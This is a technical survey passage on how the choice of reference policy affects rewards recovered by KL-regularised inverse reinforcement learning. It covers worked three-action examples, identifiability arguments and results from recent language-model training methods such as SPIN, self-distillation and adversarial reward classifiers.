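Suppose an expert makes a single decision, taking actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the temperature β is one. Because no further decisions follow, the log-ratio log(π_E/μ) gives the reward up to a constant.

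| Reference policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 |
| Skewed (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Same as the expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a uniform reference policy, actions the expert takes more often have higher rewards. With the skewed one, the expert's most frequent action has the lowest reward, because the reference policy takes it even more often than the expert does. Action 2 has the highest reward because the expert takes it three times as often as the reference policy. If the reference policy matches the expert, every reward is zero.

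An unrestricted reward reflects only how the expert departs from the reference policy. If a doctor prescribes a drug to 60 per cent of patients and the reference policy, based on colleagues at the same hospital, prescribes it to 80 per cent, the recovered reward for the drug is negative, even if the doctor considers it the best one for most patients.

The difference in reward between two actions shows the direction of the effect:

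r(1) − r(2) = β log(π_E(1)/π_E(2)) − β log(μ(1)/μ(2))

The more the assumed reference policy favours an action, the lower the recovered reward for that action. If the expert departs from a policy μ₀ but the researcher assumes μ, the recovered reward is wrong by β log(μ₀/μ), apart from potential shaping. For example, if μ₀ is uniform and the researcher assumes the skewed policy, action 1 comes out 2.08 points too low compared with the other two. If μ₀ is the skewed policy and the researcher assumes a uniform one, action 1 comes out 2.08 points too high, and the expert's habit of choosing it is mistaken for a preference.

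This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping. For a fixed reference policy, dynamics and discount factor, all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, but this no longer holds when the reference policy changes. For example, always taking action 1 earns more than always taking action 2 under the reward in the first row of the table (0.59 against −0.11) but less under the reward in the second (−0.29 against 1.10).

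The two rows agree once the KL penalty is included. Always taking action 1 has a penalty of log 3 relative to the uniform policy and log 1.25 relative to the skewed one, and the reward minus the penalty is −0.51 in both cases. For action 2, it is −1.20 in both. The expert's behaviour determines this difference, but the reward itself also depends on the reference policy.

### When the features leave something out

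The rewards in the table can take any value for each action, but the original method restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features. If the only feature marks action 3, the sole constraint on the model is that it must choose action 3 as often as the expert does, which is 10 per cent of the time.

The skewed reference policy already chooses action 3 with the required probability of 0.1, so the weight is zero and the model's policy is the reference policy itself, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With a uniform reference policy, the weight is log(2/9) (about −1.50) and the model's policy is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

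Both models match the expert's feature count exactly. But the expert takes action 1 twice as often as action 2, while the first model takes it eight times as often and the second takes both equally often. The feature has the same value for both actions, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same as in the reference policy.

A baseline that favours an action lowers the reward recovered for that action when the reward is unrestricted. It also raises the action's predicted probability when the features are too coarse to capture the expert's behaviour.

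The same thing happens with whole trajectories. In the racetrack experiment by Boularias and colleagues, one feature marked the finish line, one marked leaving the track, and one was constant. If two trajectories had the same count for each feature, the model assigned them the same relative probability as the reference policy did, however differently the car moved.

A reference policy that resembles the expert more closely doesn't necessarily produce better predictions. In the three-action example, the expert's KL divergence is 0.157 from the skewed policy and 0.201 from the uniform policy. Fitting the weight on action 3 leaves the skewed policy's divergence unchanged but reduces the uniform policy's to 0.051. The skewed policy doesn't improve because it already gives action 3 the right probability, which is all the feature can correct. Prediction after fitting therefore depends on whether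 the reference policy is right about what the features leave out.

Slack also pulls predictions towards the baseline. If each action has its own feature, the reward can fit the expert exactly. With an allowed gap of 0.1 on each feature, the model instead predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the skewed reference policy and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the uniform one. With the skewed policy, action 2's reward lead over action 1 also shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.83.

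### Using the reward again

With enough data and an unrestricted reward, both reference policies reproduce the expert, provided that each reward is used with the reference policy it was learned with. The next table shows what happens when a reward is used with a different one.

| Reward inferred with | Reused with uniform | Reused with skewed | Reused with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | Always action 1 |
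| Skewed | 0.16, 0.63, 0.21 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Always action 2 |

When a reward recovered with reference policy μ_old is reused with μ_new, the new policy for a single choice at an unchanged temperature is proportional to π_E × μ_new/μ_old, where π_E is the expert's policy. The expert's odds of action 1 against action 2 are 2 to 1, and the skewed reference policy's are 8 to 1. A reward recovered with the uniform policy already includes all of the expert's tendency towards action 1, so reusing it with the skewed policy counts the baseline twice and multiplies the odds by eight, to 16 to 1. Reusing the reward recovered with the skewed policy with a uniform one divides the odds by eight, which favours action 2 by 4 to 1.

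Whether that last result is a mistake depends on why the expert takes action 1. If the skewed policy is a real habit and the expert takes action 1 mostly automatically, a robot that shares the expert's preferences but not the habit should take action 2 most of the time. Then (0.16, 0.63, 0.21) is the right answer, and copying the expert would be wrong. If the expert takes action 1 because it works, a robot with those probabilities has discarded the most useful part of the demonstrations. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to know why it resembles the baseline.

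Optimising the reward with no penalty is even riskier. The uniform-reference reward leads to the action the expert takes most often, whereas the skewed-reference reward leads to always choosing an action the expert takes 30 per cent of the time. The skewed-reference reward is still correct, because it was only meant to explain how the expert departs from the skewed policy.

Some methods change the reference policy on purpose. Watson and colleagues compute their reward relative to a uniform policy and then penalise departures from the cloned expert. In a single choice with the temperature unchanged, the resulting policy is proportional to π_E², or (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) here. This exaggerates the expert's tendencies by counting them twice. Watson and colleagues aim to improve a policy, not to recover the expert's true reward, so the exaggeration may be useful for a robot that only has to repeat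 the demonstrated task. The result gives little information about what the expert would do in a different setting.

### Changing the temperature

Temperature also affects reuse. If a reward inferred at temperature β is reused at β′ with the same reference policy, the formula for the optimal policy gives, for a single choice,

π_new ∝ μ^(1−k) π_E^k, where k = β/β′

When k is one, the policy is the expert's policy. When k is below one, it lies between the reference policy and the expert's. When k is above one, it lies beyond the expert's, farther from the reference policy.

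| Temperature at reuse | Uniform reference policy | Skewed reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| ½ | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.31, 0.62, 0.07 |
| ¼ | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 |

People often lower the temperature to get a version of the expert with fewer random mistakes. This works with a uniform reference policy, at least if the expert's less frequent actions are mistakes. With the skewed reference policy, a lower temperature exaggerates the difference between the expert and the baseline, and at a quarter of the original temperature the expert's favourite action has almost disappeared.

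### Why behaviour cannot identify both the reward and the reference policy

The two rewards in the first table explain the same behaviour equally well, and the same is true in any decision problem. Suppose an expert has reward r, reference policy μ and temperature β. Take any other policy μ′ with the same support and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log(μ(a|s)/μ′(a|s))

For any policy π, the net payoff at each decision is then

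r′ − β log(π/μ′) = r + β log μ − β log μ′ − β log π + β log μ′ = r − β log(π/μ)

The terms in μ′ cancel, so every policy has the same net payoff under (r′, μ′) as under (r, μ) at every state and action. The optimal policy and the soft value V are also the same, so we cannot use any record of the expert's behaviour to tell the two pairs apart. Tilting whole trajectories has the same problem, because the change in the reward exactly offsets the change in the trajectory's reference probability.

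The proof doesn't use the dynamics or the discount factor, so data from other environments don't solve the problem. For entropy-regularised experts, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that such data can eliminate potential shaping and identify the reward up to a constant, provided the same reward produces behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But an entropy bonus amounts to a known, uniform reference policy. If the expert has an unknown reference policy that stays the same across the environments, these data identify only the sum r + β log μ, which is the same for many pairs of reward and reference policy.

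Changing the stakes can separate the two. Suppose an experimenter doubles every reward, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, and the expert's reference policy doesn't change. According to the table of temperatures, an expert with a uniform reference policy would take action 1 78 per cent of the time instead of 60, while an expert with the skewed one would take it only 31 per cent of the time. The log-ratio of the action probabilities at high stakes to those at low stakes equals the original reward plus a constant, and the experimenter can then calculate the reference policy from either set of choices. The experimenter must control everything the expert cares about, which is plausible in a laboratory game with payments but much less so for a commuter or a surgeon.

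Restricting the reward can also help distinguish reference policies, because β log(μ/μ′) may not be expressible in the permitted features. With only the feature for action 3, the uniform reference policy fits the expert better than the skewed one by about 0.106 in log-likelihood per observed choice, which typically gives a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 to 1 after 100 choices. But this comparison tests each reference policy together with the list of features. An expert with the skewed reference policy and a liking for action 2 would produce the same data, and the uniform policy would then fit better only because the feature for action 2 is missing.

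### Relative incentives when the baseline is known

Knowing the baseline does not remove the ambiguity in the reward caused by potential shaping. Ortega derives a similar limit for the special case where the baseline and the new behaviour are parts of one probability model.

The model is a joint distribution over a situation s, an action a and a signal z. Before the signal, the agent's behaviour is P(a|s). The signal then leads the agent to choose a new distribution over actions, which maximises expected reward plus later value minus a KL penalty for departing from P(a|s). The solution is the usual exponentially tilted one. Ortega's main assumption is that this solution is also the ordinary conditional probability P(a|s, z) from the same joint distribution. Taking logarithms gives

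r_z(a|s) + V(s, a, z) − V(s, z) = β log(P(a|s, z)/P(a|s))

where V is the value of what is known at each point. The right-hand side is β times the pointwise mutual information of the action and the signal, a measure of how strongly they go together in that situation.

Suppose the three actions are a commuter's routes. The commuter chooses them with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) overall, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on the quarter of evenings when the radio carries a traffic report. The log-ratios are again −0.29, 1.10 and 0, so the report makes route 2 three times as likely as it is overall.

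Adding ten points to V(s, z) and to the reward of every route on evenings with a report leaves both sides of the equation and the behaviour unchanged. An observer can tell that the report makes route 2 more attractive relative to route 1, but not whether the report is good news or bad. Comparing route 2's reward on evenings with and without a report requires information from outside the data to set the absolute levels.

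Ortega's assumptions also restrict which rewards are possible. Because the new behaviour is a conditional probability, the commuter's behaviour on evenings with and without a report must average out to the baseline. If reports come on a quarter of evenings, the commuter must take the three routes 87, 3 and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. If reports came on more than a third of evenings, the average for route 2 would exceed 10 per cent whatever the commuter did on the others.

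Ortega then adds the assumption that value depends only on what is known, whatever the order in which it became known. One can update the probability of a route after hearing the report, or the probability of a report after seeing the route. The log-ratio is the same in both directions, so the two sets of rewards must satisfy

r_z(a|s) − V(s, z) = r_a(z|s) − V(s, a)

A modeller can choose the rewards and final values for one order of updating, but this limits the choices for the other.

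Ortega acknowledges that the analysis depends on the new behaviour being an exact conditional probability. Most KL-regularised methods produce updates that only resemble one. The assumption is easy to satisfy for a single change in behaviour, because any shift with finite log-ratios can be a response to a sufficiently rare signal. It is harder to satisfy when one model has to explain the responses to every possible signal. Where the assumption holds, the recovered payoffs measure evidence, and it would be a mistake to treat them as separate facts about what the agent likes.

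### Reference probabilities close to zero

When the reference policy rarely takes an action, the size of that action's reward depends mostly on its reference probability. In the three-action example, lowering the reference probability of action 2 from 0.1 to 0.001 raises its reward from 1.10 to 5.70, even though the expert's policy stays the same.

Estimated baselines are least reliable where the rewards are largest. Suppose the true reference probability of action 2 is 0.001 and a researcher estimates it from 1,000 choices. There is a 37 per cent chance that the action never appears, which makes the estimated reward infinite. The estimate is 5.70 if the action appears once and 4.61 if it appears three times. A common repair is to mix the estimated policy with a little of the uniform one, but the researcher's choice of how much to mix in then determines the maximum reward. With 1 per cent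 of the uniform policy, the reward for action 2 can't exceed about 4.50.

A large reward for an action that the reference policy rarely takes does not affect the predicted behaviour as long as the reward is used with that policy, because the large reward and the small probability cancel. They no longer cancel if the reward is used with a different reference policy. For example, if a reward recovered with the reference policy (0.8, 0.001, 0.199) is used with a uniform one, the agent chooses action 2 more than 99 per cent of the time.

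With continuous actions, the problem can be hard to notice. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from a cloned expert. The cloned policies were normal distributions whose mean and variance came from a neural network. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell to almost zero away from them, which implied the most confidence where there was no data.

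For example, suppose a driver averages 50 miles an hour with a standard deviation of 5, and the reference policy averages 45. The KL divergence is 0.44 if the reference policy's standard deviation is 10, about 23 if it is 1, and about 2,500 if it is 0.1. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradients used in training grow in proportion to the inverse of the reference policy's variance. In their experiments, the collapse in variance made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies.

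A minimum variance would stop the penalty from becoming enormous, but Rudner and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. In unfamiliar states the clone's average action is also poor, so the penalty should weaken there to let the learner ignore it. Laplace distributions, which give extreme actions more probability than normal distributions, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A Gaussian process, whose variance rises away from the data, solved the problem. With this reference policy, KL-regularised learning did significantly better than the leading alternatives on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

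A reference policy with almost no variance makes all actions other than the one it favors very unlikely, so the log-ratio assigns those other actions a very large reward. A reward inferred from such a policy would therefore encourage arbitrary departures from it in unfamiliar states. This error has the opposite sign to the one that occurs when learning with the cloned reference policy, which discourages sensible departures in those states.

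### A comparison on three simulated robots

Few papers directly test the choice of reference policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* does so on three standard simulated bodies: Swimmer, Walker2d and Hopper. The experts were policies trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Chen and colleagues recovered a reward from the same demonstrations twice, once with a uniform reference policy and once with a Gaussian one. The table gives average scores per episode, with standard deviations.

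| Task | Uniform reference policy | Gaussian reference policy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 ± 28 | 208 ± 7 | 316 ± 1 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 ± 53 | 4,722 ± 230 | 5,861 ± 74 |
| Hopper | 3,414 ± 210 | 3,868 ± 80 | 4,098 ± 248 |

The uniform policy led to 90 per cent of the expert's score on Swimmer, compared with 66 per cent for the Gaussian policy. On Hopper, the uniform policy led to 83 per cent and the Gaussian to 94 per cent. If these are averages over five runs, as in the paper's main experiments, both differences are much larger than noise would explain. The difference on Walker2d is only about two standard errors.

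Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference policy matters, that its effect depends on the task, and that their method also works with a non-uniform reference policy. The results support all three conclusions, but they don't show that either baseline describes the expert more accurately.

One reason is that the Gaussian baseline has no behavioural meaning. It came from a soft actor-critic network that Chen and colleagues initialised and froze without fitting it to the demonstrations. The uniform baseline is close to correct because the experts were trained with an entropy bonus. In theory, the reward recovered with the Gaussian baseline should therefore contain an unwanted extra term, the β log(μ₀/μ) of the three-action example. If the final policies were trained with soft actor-critic, as in the paper's maze experiments, this term would not cancel when the reward was used to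 train them. That would explain the Swimmer result but not the Hopper result, where the Gaussian baseline did better.

The Hopper result may come from how the soft values are estimated. The method also samples actions from the reference policy to make these estimates, so changing the policy changes which actions they rely on. The experiment can't separate this effect from the change in how the reward is defined. The comparison also reports only scores, although the true rewards of these tasks are known and the paper compares recovered rewards with true ones on other tasks.

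A more informative test would start from an expert with a known reward and a known, non-uniform reference policy. Researchers could then recover the reward once with the correct reference policy and once with an incorrect one, compare both recovered rewards with the true reward, and reuse each under both reference policies.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports a related comparison for language models learning mathematics with a log-ratio reward. Average accuracy rose from 15.2 to 16.7 per cent for one small model and from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent for another when the reference was the policy that generated the current batch of answers instead of the model's fixed starting point. This comparison also measures task performance, and the better reference changes during training, so the meaning of the reward changes with it.

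### What could justify a baseline

When the reward is unrestricted, every reference policy with the right support fits perfectly, so a good fit can't justify the choice of reference policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes a similar point about the maximum entropy model as a whole. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, the model can find a reward that rationalises it, even if the agent doesn't choose the way the model assumes, and that reward may not be the agent's own.

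The same paper's "reference distribution", which fixes the level of reward in each state, is easy to confuse with a KL reference policy. In a single choice, changing that distribution adds the same amount to every action's reward. With the uniform-reference rewards from the first table, setting the average to zero under the uniform policy gives 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, and setting it to zero under the skewed policy gives 0.25, −0.44 and −1.54. Action 1's reward exceeds action 2's by 0.69 in both cases. Replacing the uniform KL reference policy with the skewed one changes this difference to −1.39. Kang describes an anchor action as a normalisation because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. A KL reference policy doesn't limit them either if the reward is unrestricted, but it changes the recovered preferences.

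If the reward is zero everywhere, the optimal policy is the baseline μ. Interpreting the recovered reward as the expert's preferences therefore assumes that the expert would follow μ if they had no preferences. Justifying the choice of baseline requires evidence for this assumption.

Sometimes there is direct evidence for the baseline, such as how the expert behaved before acquiring the reward in question. In *IR³* (2026), the baseline is a language model before training on human feedback, and the recovered reward is meant to explain how that training changed the model's behaviour. In animal studies, researchers can record how the animals move when the stimulus of interest is absent, for example by putting worms on a plate of uniform temperature. A baseline is harder to measure for people, because it is rarely possible to remove everything they care about, and a habit may itself be the result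 of past rewards. If a commuter takes the motorway out of habit because it used to be the fastest route, treating the habit as the baseline removes that preference from the recovered reward.

Using a comparison group, such as the weaker table tennis players, as the reference needs less justification, because it doesn't require assuming that the expert would play like a beginner if winning didn't matter. But it also supports a weaker conclusion. The recovered reward describes how the expert's play differs from the weaker players', so a robot that optimises it without their behaviour as its reference policy may neglect skills that all the players share.

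The uniform reference policy is usually chosen for convenience. It is reasonable when the actions are few and comparable, and when the reward will be reused with an entropy bonus, but even then it is an assumption about the expert.

Without good evidence for any one baseline, a researcher can compute the reward under several plausible ones and check which conclusions hold under all of them. In the three-action example, the preference between actions 1 and 2 does not hold under both reference policies, because they differ in how often someone with nothing at stake would choose each action. The reward for action 2 exceeds the reward for action 3 by log 3, or about 1.10, under both, because each reference policy takes those two actions equally often.

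## Pretrained language models as the reference policy

A language model's behaviour before fine-tuning is easy to recover, whereas nobody can observe how a person would behave without preferences. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. If they save a copy before a training stage, they can compute the exact probability it assigns to any text, so they can use it as the reference policy for that stage.

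### Text as a decision problem

When a language model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. The dynamics are deterministic because adding a given token to a given text always has the same result. Zeng, Viano and colleagues note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that the states also form a tree, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

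Because transitions are deterministic, tilting the distribution over whole responses to a given prompt gives the same policy as a KL penalty at every token. Without discounting, the expert's behaviour and the reference policy determine the total reward of each complete response, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. Potential shaping can therefore move reward between tokens without changing any prediction. For example, adding a point to one token and subtracting a point from every token that could come next leaves every response's total unchanged.

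A uniform reference policy makes little sense for text. Llama 3 chooses from about 128,000 tokens, so a uniform policy gives each one a log probability of about −11.8 and produces gibberish. Suppose the expert's text has an average log probability of −1.2 per token under the expert's own policy and −1.5 under the pretrained model. The expert's KL divergence per token is then about 10.6 from the uniform policy and 0.3 from the pretrained model. With the uniform baseline, about 97 per cent of the divergence that the reward must account for comes from ordinary fluent language, which the pretrained model already produces.

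The pretrained model also gives every token a positive probability, so no text is outside its support. Like the weaker table tennis players, the model is a comparison group, and the recovered reward describes how the experts' text differs from the model's. The model does not describe the experts' own habits, and they were not departing from a language model when they wrote the demonstrations.

### Rewards from demonstrations

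For a prompt x and a complete response y, the tilted policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy, called μ in earlier sections. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, choose the reward under which this policy gives the experts' responses the highest likelihood. To improve the reward, their algorithm raises it on the experts' responses and lowers it on responses from the current policy. This is the familiar comparison of the expert's feature counts with the model's, with a neural network in place of the features.

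A bounded reward keeps the policy near the reference even when the demonstrations are extreme. Li and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the only demonstration is of the third. Supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, moves all the probability to the third response. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2 and β is one, reward learning gives that response a probability of 79 per cent with a uniform reference policy, but only 45 per cent with a reference policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

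Training a separate reward network takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues also propose writing the reward as β log(π/π_ref) and training only the policy. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known use of this log-ratio, fits it to pairs of responses that people have ranked.

With an unrestricted policy, this substitution removes most of the baseline's influence. Li and colleagues derive a gradient equal to the average gradient of log(π/π_ref) on the experts' responses minus its average gradient on the policy's own responses. Because π_ref is fixed, it contributes nothing to either term, and the gradient of log π always averages to zero over the policy's own responses. This leaves the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The practical algorithm differs because it passes the difference between the two log-ratios through a logistic function and reuses responses from earlier versions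 of the policy. The reference policy then affects how much weight each pair of responses gets.

Zixiang Chen and colleagues had proposed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) as a game between two players. It is the special case in which the model generates its responses only once, before training. In later rounds, the model from the previous round generates the responses and acts as the reference policy.

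Li and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 60.3 after one round of SPIN and to 61.0 after two. The more general method also reached 61.0 at its best setting, so more frequent generation made little difference.

Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with the version that trains a separate reward network. On a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, SPIN raised the starting model's score from 5.37 to 6.16 in the first round, but the score fell to 3.29 in the second. The version with a separate reward scored 6.33 in the first round and 6.60 in the second. SPIN also replaces its reference policy in each round, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the separate reward or the more stable reference prevented a similar drop.

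### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem. They start from inverse soft-Q learning, a method that fits soft action values to demonstrations. For one expert response, its objective is

Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) − V(s₁)

Each term in the sum is the reward that Q implies for one token. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) in every term makes all the soft values outside the differences Q − V cancel, since the value after the last token is zero. The objective becomes

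Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises. The proof requires no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. It is a case of the agreement between maximum likelihood and the min-max approach under deterministic dynamics, with a uniform reference policy.

The fine-tuned model's log probabilities, log π_SFT, are therefore one of the compatible rewards. The paper also proves that the error in the policy bounds the error in the reward, but that theorem assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence does not include.

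For further training, *Beyond Imitation* uses a different reward:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

Here π_half is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 1 to 3 per cent in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of 1.10, while one whose probability rose from 40 to 50 per cent gets 0.22.

The paper justifies the subtraction with a bound that assumes the two models have the same underlying task reward. If they did, the log-ratios of the remaining tokens would add up to the same total whatever the model wrote next, so we could learn nothing from them. The inversion formula gives a better justification, because with the checkpoint as the reference policy, the log-ratio is the reward that explains how the finished model differs from the checkpoint.

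The paper illustrates the reward with a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When the researchers changed the overtime multiplier in a correct solution from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward and the rewards for most other tokens changed little. This suggests that the log-ratio can locate an error, though it is only one example.

### The experiments with a checkpoint baseline

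The experiments used 100,000 prompts from Open-Orca, along with answers written by language models. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on these data, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

GPT-4o compared the new models' answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new model won, with ties counting as half. In each cell, the first figure is for the full method and the second is for a version that uses only log π_SFT.

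| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 / 49.8 | 62.5 / 46.4 | 62.7 / 46.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 / 46.6 | 55.2 / 44.9 | 59.8 / 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 / 44.5 | 60.7 / 40.3 | 59.3 / 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 / 50.6 | 58.9 / 48.1 | 66.8 / 48.8 |

In every case, the full method won more than half of the comparisons and had a higher win rate than SPIN. Removing the baseline lowered the win rate by 10 to 20 points, and in 11 of the 12 cases the model then did worse than it had without the extra training.

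*Beyond Imitation* attributes the loss to length bias. Log probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token answer scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100. The model therefore learns to stop early. The checkpoint's log probabilities are similar in size, so subtracting them removes most of this bias.

The bias would not arise if training kept the regularizer that matches the reward, which is an entropy bonus for log π_SFT and a KL penalty towards the checkpoint for the log-ratio. The fine-tuned model would then already be optimal at β = 1, whatever the lengths of its answers. But the experiments gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.00001, so training optimized the reward almost alone, and the choice of baseline mattered a lot.

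The experiment does not show that the baseline has to be a behavioural one. The reward log π_SFT omits the constant that would make it a log-ratio against a uniform policy. With a vocabulary of 128,000, including that constant would add about 11.8 to the reward for each token and strongly favour long answers. Subtracting a constant from log π_SFT to make the average reward zero would show how much of the gain comes from correcting for length and how much comes from the checkpoint's behaviour.

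The checkpoint may also overcorrect. The log-ratio is positive on average over text that the finished model writes, since this average is the KL divergence from the checkpoint. Longer answers therefore tend to receive slightly higher rewards. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so part of the improvement could come from longer answers if GPT-4o rates them higher.

How the reward was divided among the tokens also affected training. Giving the same total at the end of the response leaves the best policy unchanged, but for Mistral it reduced the AlpacaEval win rate from 61.0 to 46.6. Adding back the soft values that shaping lets one omit also lowered every win rate, by 2 to 9 points. Even when two rewards have the same best policy in theory, one can be much harder to learn from if it is noisy or arrives late.

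The researchers also varied the checkpoint, and for all four models, performance was best with one from about halfway through fine-tuning. They suggest that an early checkpoint makes the log-ratios large and noisy, while a late one is so similar to the finished model that little signal remains.

Using the halfway point as the baseline therefore suits the training algorithm but makes the reward harder to interpret. If the model learned to follow instructions in the first half of fine-tuning and to structure its explanations in the second, the reward reflects only the second skill. The pretrained model would be a better baseline for finding out what the demonstrations taught, though a worse one for further training.

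### A model that has seen the answer

The expert's part in the log-ratio can also go to the same model with extra information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use the reward

r(x, y, c) = log π(y|x, c) − log π_k(y|x)

where c is a demonstration for that prompt and π_k is the current policy, which acts as the baseline. Maximising this reward moves the model towards what it would write with the demonstration in view.

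The method assumes that the model with the demonstration behaves like the best policy close to the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model has to choose the correct call to a software tool. Accuracy was 42 per cent without demonstrations and 100 per cent with them. The model with demonstrations also stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 rather than 1.26. High accuracy is unsurprising when the prompt contains a correct example, but all 50 of the reasoning traces they inspected were also valid.

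A demonstration can change the probability of a token for reasons unrelated to whether the token helps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that two equally correct answers can receive different rewards. If the demonstration triples the probability of one answer and leaves the other unchanged, the first receives a reward that is log 3 higher, and training shifts probability towards it. A reward for correctness alone would leave their relative probabilities as they were in the base model.

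Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, tested whether such log-ratios distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. For competition mathematics, they compared a model's probabilities after a helpful explanation with a baseline, its probabilities after a plausible but wrong one. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Five ways of training with these token scores reached between 24 and 34 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for a reward based only on the final answer.

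In a biology task, a related method that put the correct answer in the prompt had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92, and training improved accuracy by about 27 per cent. The model and the training method also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless identify a check that takes little compute and that anyone using a log-ratio reward could run before training. They also explain that the log-ratio should work if the two distributions are the true probabilities of each token given eventual success and given eventual failure, because Bayes' rule then implies that it ranks tokens by the chance of success. Distributions produced from two written explanations may not meet this condition.

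### Comparing expert text with the policy's own

Other methods from 2026 train a classifier to distinguish the experts' text from the current policy's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces one called PARED, which restricts the classifier to eight features of each response, along with their squares and products. The features are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the response came from an expert.

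PARED has two baselines. The classifier compares the experts' responses with a mixture of the policy's initial and recent responses, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the fixed model from which training started. The initial and recent data get equal weight each time the classifier is retrained, so the reward would still favour whatever distinguishes the experts from the starting model even if the policy's recent responses matched the experts on every feature. The reward does not push the policy away from the starting model in behaviour that the features do not capture.

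The main experiments used 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone won 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, and adding PARED raised this to 85.8 per cent. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning reached only 73.8 per cent, so the demonstrations contributed information about how to combine the features. With a Gemma model, the simple average did better than PARED, winning 75.9 per cent compared with 61.8 per cent.

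To test what happens when the baseline stays fixed while the policy changes, Wiliński and colleagues also trained the classifier once, froze it and continued to optimise the policy. The classifier gave longer responses a higher reward, and the policy's average response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's responses as more expert-like than the experts' responses, but the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. Retraining the classifier during optimisation kept the average length near 648 tokens.

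The frozen reward correctly reflected a difference between the experts and the initial policy, but it did not indicate when the policy had gone far enough. Without the length feature, the frozen and retrained versions had similar win rates, at 83.7 and 84.6 per cent, so length was the main problem.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the classifier, which is not restricted to named features. The method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), rewards the policy with the classifier's probability that an answer came from the experts, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near its initial version. The classifier receives only the final answer, so the demonstrations don't need to include reasoning.

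RAL matched training with an exact correctness reward on four-digit multiplication. On a task that required short programs, it outperformed training with the exact reward when the classifier had 32 billion parameters, although it also trained for longer. Expert answers alone can therefore be enough when a capable classifier can learn what makes them correct.

### Which model is the reference?

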